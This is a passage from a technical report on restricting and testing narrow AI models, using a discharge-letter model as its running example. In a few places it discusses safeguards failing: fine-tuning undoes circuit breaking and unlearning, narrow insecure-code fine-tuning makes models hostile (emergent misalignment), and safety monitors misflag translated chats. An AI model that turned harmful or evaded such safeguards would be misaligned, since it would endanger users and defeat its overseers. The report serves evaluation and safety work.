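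Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, deleting only the medical words and phrases within documents did less damage to biology than deleting whole documents. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, deleting words and phrases was equivalent to cutting the computing spent on medical text to 1/7,000, while deleting documents was equivalent to cutting it to about 1/30. With the word and phrase deletions, the model scored around chance on two medical exams. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers can use the leftover text during pretraining to make a model harder to fine-tune on the excluded subject.

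A filtered model can still use the removed facts if someone supplies them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes the same limit for models that can search the web. The letter model cannot avoid this limit, because its job is to read what it receives.

Filtering may also work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Another team's models, trained on text filtered for toxic content, were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. If they are right, requiring that a model lack knowledge of virology is more realistic than requiring that it be incapable of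 insulting a patient.

### Fine-tuning a small model

Training a new model is expensive. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* were done under a $476,000 computing contract, which is more than most organisations that want a model for one job can afford. They are more likely to download a small general model and fine-tune it on a few thousand examples.

O'Brien and colleagues built the classifier in their filter from ModernBERT, a general model of written text. They gave it a new output layer that produces a single score and trained it on 198,184 documents with known labels. The result is a limited-purpose model that can't be prompted to write an essay. But someone with the model file could attach a different output layer and train the network for another task, because it retains most of what it learned about language.

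A fine-tuned model that still produces text keeps far more of its old abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that safety fine-tuning often suppresses abilities without removing them, and that later fine-tuning can unintentionally undo the suppression. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever an unwanted subject comes up. The protection quickly failed when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models regained none of the excluded knowledge from the same fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a safeguarded general model on its own discharge letters could therefore remove the safeguards by accident.

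### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also add unwanted behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they discovered this by accident. They called it emergent misalignment. It differs from a weakened safeguard, where a model only stops refusing harmful requests.

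According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and methods of fine-tuning. It even appears when the fine-tuning consists of a single rank-1 adapter, which changes one weight matrix W to

W + uvᵀ

where u and v are two lists of numbers. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, the developers train only 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Keeping a change small therefore does not keep its effects narrow.

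Researchers disagree about the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the models had learned something like a malicious persona from the insecure code. A later team compared a model's internal activity when it was told to be evil and when it was told to be kind, and found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along the direction of the difference. Others argue that general bad behaviour is easier to learn than bad behaviour confined to one task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that such explanations rely on manipulating a model's internals in subjectively defined ways, and examines how similar the training examples and the affected questions already appear to the model before fine-tuning.

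Some evidence does suggest that the broad damage from narrow fine-tuning depends on the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varies across questions, and that they could partly predict it from the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. They also varied the training schedule but found no convincing case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad damage.

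The size of the effect is uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that scores for identical outputs change substantially with the judge or threshold used, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. To address this, the paper proposes pairing each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and comparing the two fine-tuned models.

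Developers who fine-tune a model that generates free-form text should test it on subjects outside its task, before and after fine-tuning, even though the requirements don't mention those subjects.

### Pruning, and why skills do not come in separable parts

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network. If each skill had its own neurons, developers could delete the neurons for everything else. Michaud and colleagues tried this by scoring each neuron according to how much the error on the wanted task changed when they removed it:

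score = | average error with the neuron − average error without it |

They deleted neurons in order of score, starting with the lowest, and then trained the remaining network a little more on the wanted task to repair the damage.

They first tested this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks, each with its own three switches. They wanted to keep one family's combined task and remove the other's. They deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping the wanted task recoverable, but a little training often brought back some of the unwanted task too. Many neurons mattered to both families. The overlap varied with the random starting weights, so two networks with the same design and data could give different results.

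Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills separate. One popular explanation for why they overlap, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons.

Michaud and colleagues got better results by adding a reward for tidiness. They trained the network further on the wanted task while minimising

error + λR, where R = Σ √(sum of the squares of one neuron's weights)

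and the sum Σ runs over all the neurons. This penalty is called the group lasso. Each term is the overall size of one neuron's weights. Reducing that size by 0.01 saves the same amount whether the neuron is large or already close to zero, so a neuron that contributes nothing to the wanted task shrinks all the way. If the penalty used the squared size instead, the saving would fade as the neuron shrank, and many weak neurons would survive. After 10,000 steps with λ = 0.001, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons than before, and could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. They only tried a small amount of retraining, so a more patient attempt might have succeeded.

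### Pruning against distillation

In distillation, the student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, which contain more information than labels do. For a blurred digit the teacher may give 70% to "8", 25% to "6" and 5% to everything else, and the student learns from all these numbers. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer i. It is zero only if the two agree completely.

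Michaud and colleagues compared pruning, distillation and training from scratch as ways to build a network that reads only even handwritten digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning and distillation both used an existing network that read all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. Pruning produced smaller networks from fewer examples than the other two methods. It could also reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the others could not do consistently.

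They repeated the comparison with language models, with predicting Python code as the narrow task. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, by removing between half and 95% of its neurons and many of the channels that carry information between layers, then trained it again on Python. For a given size and error, this needed far less data than training a new model or distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. They call the finding tentative. The comparison also favors pruning because it leaves out the data Meta used to train the original model, though this is fair for a developer who can download that model free.

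Deleting parts at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels. After some retraining, the carefully pruned model had an error of about 1.300 and the randomly pruned one 1.301. They take this as a sign that the model has no separate set of Python neurons. But the result may be partly due to how they scored the parts when choosing which to delete. Measuring every part's effect directly would have taken too long, so they estimated it. The estimates correlated well with the true effects for neurons (0.80) but hardly at all for channels (0.05), so the careful choice of channels was close to random.

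Michaud and colleagues tested the digit and Python models only on the narrow task, so neither comparison shows whether the excluded capabilities are gone. The pruned digit reader may still recognise a 7, for example. *PruneForget* (2026) addresses this problem more directly for image models by using examples of the unwanted material to decide which weights to delete.

Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's ability consists of many task-specific mechanisms or comes from one unified algorithm. The answer affects every method of making a narrow model from a general one. If there are many mechanisms, developers should be able to transfer the few they need, but if there is a single algorithm, a narrow model may never be as strong as a general one.

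### Unlearning, with and without distillation

Unlearning, unlike pruning, leaves the model its original size. Developers prepare a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted ability, and a retain set of things the model should still do well. A simple method is to train the model to minimise

(error on the retain set) − (error on the forget set)

so that it gets worse at one while staying good at the other. Other methods push the model towards random guesses, or disturb its internal activity, whenever it processes the forget set.

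Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether even perfect unlearning would last. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. On ordinary tests, the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. The same happened with models that appeared to have lost multiplication and division.

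They also trained a network that started with random weights to copy the English-only model's outputs. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The traces of Korean were in the bilingual model's weights, and training a new network on the outputs did not transfer them.

A practical method follows from this. Developers suppress the ability by unlearning, then distil the suppressed model into a blank one. The students in Lee and colleagues' tests resisted relearning far better than models that had only gone through unlearning, and some came close to models trained on filtered data. A cheaper variant damages the suppressed model instead of starting from nothing:

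new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

Distillation then repairs the damage. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to erase, and β scales the noise. At its strongest, the method did as well as filtering while using 60–80% of the computing, and the developers had to label only 0.01% of the data. The results were weaker when the method was used on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, to remove the biological and cyber knowledge covered by the test that O'Brien and colleagues drew on. The MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and rival methods offered a similar balance of robustness and usefulness. Lee and colleagues think they used too little data for distillation.

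### Testing whether an ability is absent or only hidden

The Korean experiment shows that testers cannot use a model's answers alone to establish that it lacks an ability. A low score is still their starting point, but it can understate or overstate what the model can do.

A model may score too well because the answers are easy to guess. On the original biology test, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. A model may also score badly because the format is unfamiliar, so they gave both their filtered and unfiltered models extra practice on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. On the excluded subject, the filtered model's score rose from 33.9% to 35.8% and the unfiltered model's from 43.6% to 45.6%. The gap stayed about the same, so the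 filtered model scored lower because it lacked knowledge of the subject.

Testers can then try harder to bring the ability out. They can put solved examples in the prompt, search automatically for prompts that work, or alter the model's internal activity directly. They can fine-tune the model on something harmless and see whether the ability returns, as it did with circuit breaking. They should also supply relevant documents or tools if real users would have them. Testers should combine these methods too, because every safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tested failed when they fine-tuned the model and also gave it the relevant passage.

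The most informative test is to teach the candidate model the excluded subject and measure how fast it learns. Because any network can learn something new, testers should compare its speed with that of a second model of the same design that was never trained on the subject, using the same data for both. If, for example, the candidate reaches a passing score in 50 steps and the comparison model needs 5,000, the candidate's ability was hidden. If both need about 5,000, it was probably absent. Testers should try several learning rates and use the fastest result, as Lee and colleagues did, because an attacker would do the same.

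Comparison models are expensive, and a developer who could afford one might prefer to use it as the product.

### "Must not do" and "must not be able to"

A requirement can forbid a behaviour or an ability. If f is the model, "must not do" means:

for every input x that the application passes to the model, f(x) is not a forbidden output.

"Must not be able to" covers much more:

for every model g that somebody could make from f with a budget b, and for every input x, g(x) is not a forbidden output.

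The clause has to specify the attacker's budget. With unlimited money, an attacker could overwrite every weight and train a new model, so no network would pass. A sensible limit is the cost of training a blank network to have the same ability, because an attacker who has to spend more than that gains nothing from having f.

Every route can produce a model that meets a "must not do" clause, provided that the tests cover the inputs the model will receive. They differ in how well they support a "must not be able to" clause:

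| Route | Support for "must not be able to" |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch on task data | Strong, if the data contain no trace of the ability |
| Filtering the pretraining data | Good for named areas of knowledge, up to a modest budget; none if the attacker can supply the missing facts |
| Fine-tuning | None for abilities that the original model had |
| Distillation into a blank network | Good in small experiments, if the teacher does not display the ability |
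| Pruning | Some in toy networks with the group lasso; little evidence for language models |
| Unlearning alone | Very little, since brief fine-tuning reverses it |

Many applications need only the weaker clause, the promise about behaviour. The pharmacy chain's message sorter runs behind software that accepts only four labels. If the chain keeps the model on its own servers, protecting the weights from theft is a matter of securing those servers. Whether limiting the model would make a break-in less harmful is a separate security question. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no such software to rely on, and strangers can retrain the model, so a promise about its behaviour is worth little.

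The practices with the letter model fall in between, because copies of it are on dozens of computers. If they wanted to exclude an ability beyond the recovery of names, they could write: "After 20 hours of fine-tuning on one named processor with a named dataset, the model scores no more than two percentage points higher on the excluded subject than a model of the same design that never learned it." A tester could check this clause, and a model built by fine-tuning a downloaded one would probably fail it. The practices would then have to choose between a more expensive way of building the model and a weaker clause.

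## How is such a model tested against its requirements?

Apart from the clauses that exclude capabilities, most clauses in the letter model's requirements document concern how well the model does its job. Clause 4, for example, requires fewer than 1 wrong dose in 1,000 extracted entries, with 95% confidence. To check this, testers first have to work out how many entries to test.

### How many entries?

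Suppose the model gets a share p of doses wrong, and an error in one entry makes an error in another no more likely. The chance that n entries are all correct is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want n to be so large that a model exactly at the limit would get through without an error at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 entries without an error, and for p = 0.0001 it gives 29,956. The result is approximately 3/p. With eight medicines per letter, the two samples require 375 and 3,745 letters.

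Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, apply the same formula to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. They set the software's age threshold just high enough to stop every under-18 in the test, then count how many adults it also stops. In a simulation, the threshold was 26.9 years with 600 minors but 25.1 with 1,500, because the smaller sample included one unusually high estimate. They also warn that choosing a threshold after seeing the results can make a system look more reliable than it is. The practices should therefore fix the letter model's settings, including how readily it refers a letter, before anyone opens the test set.

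A test that allows no errors is also hard on good models. A model that gets 1 dose in 2,000 wrong is twice as good as Clause 4 requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 entries without an error. Testers can allow a few errors if they enlarge the sample to keep the same confidence:

| Errors allowed | Entries needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 passes |
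|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

They have to choose a row before the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for making the choice. If p₀ is the limit and p is the error rate that the developers expect, then

n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

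where a depends on the accepted risk of failing a good model and b on the accepted risk of passing a bad one. For risks of 20% and 5%, a is 0.84 and b is 1.645. With p₀ = 0.001 and p = 0.0005, the answer is about 20,000 entries, or 25 days' post. If each of two pharmacists spends 20 seconds on an entry, the labelling takes them about 220 hours in all.

### Subgroups and clustered errors

Clause 5 applies the same limit separately to five groups of patients and letters. Suppose the practices extend the list to ten groups that do not overlap. They would need ten samples of 2,995 entries, or 29,950 in total, with no errors. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 in every group would pass about once in three million attempts. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 134,000. The practices would have to allow some errors and collect far more letters, or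 shorten the list.

Sampling the post at random also fills the smaller groups slowly. Children account for 2% of entries, so the testers would need about 150,000 entries, or 187 working days' post, to find 2,995 from children. Collecting children's letters separately is quicker. Wiesbrock points out that such a sample should otherwise match the proportions found within the group, so the children's letters should come from the three hospitals in proportion to the number of children each treats.

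If the model must pass in all ten groups before anybody uses it, 95% confidence for each group is enough, because a model that is too inaccurate in even one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But the practices might approve each group separately and use the model wherever it passes. A model exactly at the limit in all ten groups would then have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of being approved for at least one. Raising the confidence to 99.5% per group lowers that chance to about 5%, but each group's test then requires 5,296 error-free entries. Developers who retrain a failed model and test it again face the same problem, because each new test is another chance for a bad model to pass.

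Errors in the same letter are seldom independent. If a scan cuts off the edge of a page, the model may get all eight doses wrong. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of entries per letter and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same letter. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.4, so the testers need about 7,190 entries from 899 letters. If errors always come eight at a time, ρ is 1 and they need 2,995 letters. They can avoid the problem by drawing 2,995 single entries at random from a year's post, instead of checking every entry in a few hundred letters. SMIRK's 208,884 test images are weaker evidence than their number suggests for the same reason, since many of them come from the same simulated scene.

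This arithmetic would be the same for a general-purpose model that an application restricts to discharge letters, because the sample size depends on the clause, not on how the developers built the model.

### The operational profile

The calculation also assumes that the test sample has the same mix of inputs as the model will receive in use. Engineers call this mix the operational profile, which gives the probability that the next input will be of each kind. Testing against it is established practice for conventional software and is backed by industry standards, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) applies the idea to neural networks, where testing also requires a representative test set and many samples.

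As with the quiz publisher and the pharmacy, the same model can get very different scores on different mixes of test cases. A customer who was promised 90% accuracy could therefore reject a good model because the test mix doesn't match real use. In an example from Wiesbrock, a system for telling cats from dogs scores 90.7% on Germany's real mix of the two, but only 86% on a test with too many dogs.

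A mismatch can be harder to see than that. Suppose the two pharmacists disagree about 1% of the test entries, and the testers quietly drop them. If the model gets 1 in 20 of these entries wrong, these entries add 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to its error rate in use, which is half of what Clause 4 allows. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because the testers would drop the disputed entries from that too. This is why Clause 6 has a third pharmacist settle disagreements.

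The profile can also change after the test. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the probability of failure as

Σ pᵢ / (2 + tᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of use that falls into category i, and tᵢ is the number of tests in that category, all of them passed. Suppose the three hospitals supply 50%, 40% and 10% of the entries, and the model has passed 1,500, 1,200 and 300 tests on them. The estimate is 0.0010. If the first and third hospitals then swap shares, perhaps because a ward moves, the estimate rises to 0.0021. The model has made no new errors, but half its work now comes from the hospital with the least evidence. The practices should test more of that hospital's letters.

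They can at least sample their own post, but the maker of a driverless train can't easily rely on a random sample of journeys, because almost none would include a person on the tracks. Wiesbrock's method starts with a structured list of things the train may meet, such as tracks, signals and weather. Engineers state how often each occurs and how they depend on each other. A program then calculates the probability of every combination and draws test cases, which a simulator can run. Ideally, engineers would keep dividing the categories until the system was equally likely to fail throughout each one, though Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly achievable.

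Engineers can also reweight old test results to fit a new profile. If a category makes up 10% of the test but 50% of use, each error in it counts five times. They then have to recalculate their confidence in the result, because it depends heavily on a small part of the sample.

### Tests built from the requirements

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs, but not how much harm a mistake on it could do. If methotrexate accounts for 1 entry in 2,000, a sample of 20,000 will include it about ten times, which is too few to show that the model handles it safely. Testers therefore also write tests for particular clauses of the requirements. They can prove mathematically that a model meets a few clauses for every possible input, but they have to test most clauses with examples.

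*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that adapts software testing to language models. Testers draw a grid that lists abilities, such as handling negation, down the side and three types of test across the top. A minimum-functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test checks that a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new surname, leaves every entry the same. A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. Templates make it easy to produce many cases. For the letter model, 50 drugs, four doses of each and ten ways of writing the frequency would give 2,000 one-line letters.

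These tests exposed basic faults in three commercial services that classified text as positive or negative. The services failed 90% to 100% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". In a separate study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The services date from 2019, so the scores are outdated, but the test types are still in use.

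Invariance and directional tests are examples of metamorphic testing, an older technique from software engineering. A metamorphic test checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs. In the notation of Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, it has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

which means that if the inputs stand in relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in relation Rₒ. The practices could write these four tests:

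- Minimum functionality: a letter contains only "Stop warfarin. Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily." The model must output one entry, for apixaban.
- Invariance: the tester changes the patient's surname to "Daily". Every entry must stay the same.
- Directional: the tester blurs the scan a little more each time. The model may begin to refer the letter, but must never change a dose.
- Metamorphic, with three inputs: the tester joins two letters' lists of medicines, with no drug in common, into one letter. The model must output exactly the entries that it gave for the two lists separately.

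The last three work on unlabelled letters, so the practices could run them on a whole year's post without paying pharmacists to label it. But a model that never outputs entries would pass all three, so they cannot replace Clause 4.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, programmed 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. The models failed 18% of the tests on average. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms occurred because it is hard to change ordinary language without changing its meaning. Tests of a limited-purpose model should produce fewer false alarms, because testers can choose changes that are safe for its one task, such as a new surname.

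The relation that a metamorphic test checks can itself be wrong. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) turns CheckList's ideas into nine kinds of metamorphic test for prompted language models. One example changes "common" to "not uncommon" in the question "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" and requires the answer to reverse. "Not uncommon" means fairly common, so a model that correctly answers "no" to both questions would fail. The study also used only 50 records for each of two tasks. Even if a model passed on all 50, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 6%.

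Tools now automate much of this work. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool that applies metamorphic relations to unlabelled text. Users can add their own task by describing the prompts in a short file, which suits a team whose model is fine-tuned for one job.

### Models with the same score

Suppose the developers train the letter model ten times on the same letters, changing only the random starting weights, and all ten versions pass Clause 4. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that such models can still behave very differently in use. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data.

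In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 with different random seeds. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated pictures. A larger classifier with much more initial training had the same problem.

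D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the new one. The gap in accuracy between skin types was larger in some copies of a skin-condition model than in others, although they call that result exploratory.

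With underspecification, the training data leave several solutions open, and the random seed determines which one each copy learns. One copy of the letter model may recognise doses by the word "mg" and another by their place in a table, and the two will give the same results until a hospital redesigns the table. A fault in the data, by contrast, tends to affect every copy, as when doctors have drawn ink marks around the suspicious moles in the training pictures and the copies learn from the ink.

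A narrow purpose doesn't prevent this, since the retina and skin models each had one job. But it does make the changes that matter, such as a new camera, easier to list and test for. The practices should test the exact model file they will install, and Clause 10's rule about retrained models should apply even when a model is retrained on the same letters. Developers can also train several copies and choose the one that does best on the requirement-based tests. D'Amour and colleagues' findings suggest that requiring sensible behaviour need not lower the ordinary test score. The chosen copy still needs a fresh test for Clause 4.

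*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) later concluded that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. It describes a way to train models that agree on familiar data but differ elsewhere, and warns that a model can do well on one unfamiliar test set by accident. The remedy is more information specific to the task. For example, training on rotated pictures may help a model identify flowers, but not traffic signs. Equally accurate models can also yield different explanations of their decisions, as Brunet and colleagues showed in work that *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) builds on. A hospital that chose a model for its sensible explanations might get different ones after retraining it. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) looks for another symptom in a model of prostate cancer risk,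 checking whether the predicted risk keeps moving in one direction as a single input rises, where clinicians would expect it to.

### Recognising out-of-scope inputs

All these tests leave open what happens when a document from outside the operating domain arrives. Clause 8 requires the model to refer it to a pharmacist. An out-of-scope detector usually gives each input a score for unfamiliarity and flags those above a threshold. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

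d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of numbers the network computes internally for the new letter, μ is the average of these lists over the training letters, and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. If there were only one number, d would be its distance from the average in standard deviations.

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if out-of-scope inputs are rare. In 20 working days, the practices receive 2,000 letters. Suppose 20 are out of scope, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

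- correct flags: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- false alarms: 1,980 × 0.02 ≈ 40

Of about 59 flags, 19 are right, or roughly a third. The practices can accept this, because typing 40 extra letters takes only about 75 minutes. The missed letter worries them more, because the detector catches 95% and Clause 8 requires 99%. They could lower the threshold until the detector wrongly flagged 1 in 5 ordinary letters, the most that Clause 8 allows, but then only about 1 flag in 21 would be right. SMIRK had no harmless fallback like typing, because the car did not brake for objects that SMIRK's safety cage rejected.

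Recent results make a 2% false-alarm rate look optimistic for many kinds of text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that, when set to give 95% true positives, reduced the false positive rate from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarisation task, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on a translation task. If out-of-scope texts count as the positives, the reduced rates would mean about 92 and 1,393 false alarms among the practices' 1,980 ordinary letters.

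General-purpose language models are not reliably better at rejecting inputs that fall outside a set of categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) gave four of them the text of 2,909 scanned documents that belonged to none of 16 categories. Depending on the prompt, two of the models rejected between 37.2% and 64.2% of the documents. The other two rejected between 3.1% and 20.1% and put most of the rest into one of the 16 categories. Even the higher scores may overstate the models' ability, because the study did not measure how often they wrongly rejected documents that did belong, and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

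A detector can also flag inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors that look for unsafe behaviour in chat models. One of them combined a classifier of unsafe text with the Mahalanobis distance, at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, it flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data for the distance measure cut this to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as much unsafe behaviour as before (44.8%). If a fourth hospital joins the scheme, adding a few of its letters to the detector's data might similarly stop it from flagging nearly all the others, although the model would still have to pass Clause 4 on that hospital's letters.

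The National Academies explain that a novelty detector works only if the network has learned features that distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. A network that has learned to find doses may not have learned to use patients' names, so the detector can miss a letter about two patients. The short list in Clause 8 helps because ordinary code can check for some of its items. The code can identify the language, look up the sending hospital and count the patient numbers on the page.

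Testing the detector also takes many documents. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of one kind of out-of-scope document, the testers need 299 examples of that kind, and the detector must catch them all. The practices receive about one out-of-scope letter a day, so collecting 299 would take about a year even if every letter were of the same kind. The testers will have to borrow documents from elsewhere or make them up, and hope that these resemble the real ones.

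### Drift

Once a model is in use, its inputs or the right answers to them may change gradually or suddenly, which engineers call drift. The National Academies find little in research, standards or engineering practice about how to evaluate machine-learning systems after deployment, although they need continuous evaluation.

Some changes show up in the inputs, so the practices can track each hospital's share of the post, the length of letters and the share that the model refers, and compare these with the test sample. For changes that show up as errors, Clause 10 stops the model if pharmacists correct more than 25 wrong doses in 16,000 entries. If the error rate doubled from the limit of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 and pharmacists still caught 90% of errors, they would make about 29 corrections on average, and the count would pass 25 about seven times in ten. But if the rate rose to 1 in 40 for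 children only, the average count would be just 21, and it would pass 25 less than one time in five. The practices should therefore count corrections separately for each group in Clause 5.

Drift is hardest to notice when the right answer changes but the input looks the same. *Towards Requirements Engineering for RAG Systems* (Sporsem and Ulfsnes, 2025) describes a maritime company that used GPT-4 to draft replies to ships' captains, based on 500,000 of its past answers. One draft would have been excellent a few years earlier, but a new rule had made it wrong, and nothing in the captain's question showed this. The company's data scientists tried adding the current rules, but the system then answered questions about passenger ships with rules for container ships. They settled for a filter that let staff exclude answers from before a given year, though choosing the right filter took years of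 experience. Staff also checked every draft.

The letter model only copies from the letter it is given, so it can't repeat an outdated answer in this way. But a hospital could start writing the total daily dose where it used to write the dose to take each time. The letters would look the same, and the model would copy the number correctly. A pharmacist comparing the entry with the letter would find that they matched, so the number of corrections would not rise either. The practices would need the hospital to tell them about the change.

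## Which requirements can be proved mathematically?

After 2,995 test entries without an error, the practices know that the letter model rarely gets a dose wrong, but the next letter could still be an exception. A mathematical proof can rule out exceptions by showing that a network meets a condition for every input in a stated region, tested or not. So far, engineers can do this only for fairly small networks, and only for requirements that they can write as formulas.

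### Bounding a network's output

A trained network is a fixed formula, so engineers can reason about it as they would about any other. Take a tiny network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The neurons h₁ and h₂ are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute a sum and replace a negative result with 0. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Nobody can test every pair of inputs, because there are infinitely many.

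Bound propagation works out the range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ has the same range, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because h₁ can reach 1 only when x₂ is 0, and h₂ only when x₂ is 1.

Splitting the range of x₂ at 0.5 gives a tighter bound:

| Range of x₂ | Bound on h₁ | Bound on h₂ | Bound on y |
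|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Every input falls into one of the two halves, so y never exceeds 1.5. The true maximum is 1, which the network reaches whenever x₁ is 1. Cutting the range into k equal slices gives a bound of 1 + 1/k, so proving that y never exceeds 1.01 would take 100 slices.

It is often better to carry formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. If z lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

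y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 1/2 ≤ 1.5

Because x₂ cancels out, this proves the requirement without any splitting.

Splitting on the neurons gives the exact maximum. Each ReLU either passes on its sum or outputs 0, so two neurons have four combinations. If both pass on their sums, y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The other combinations give x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 0, none of which can exceed 1 either. However, a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations to check.

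A verification tool can also show that a model violates a requirement. If an engineer tries to prove that y never exceeds 0.9, the tool can return a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.3, where y is 1. If the tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample in the time allowed, the engineer still does not know whether the model meets the requirement.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to prove properties of a prototype of these networks. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the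 inputs vary continuously, so a fault could lie between the simulated cases.

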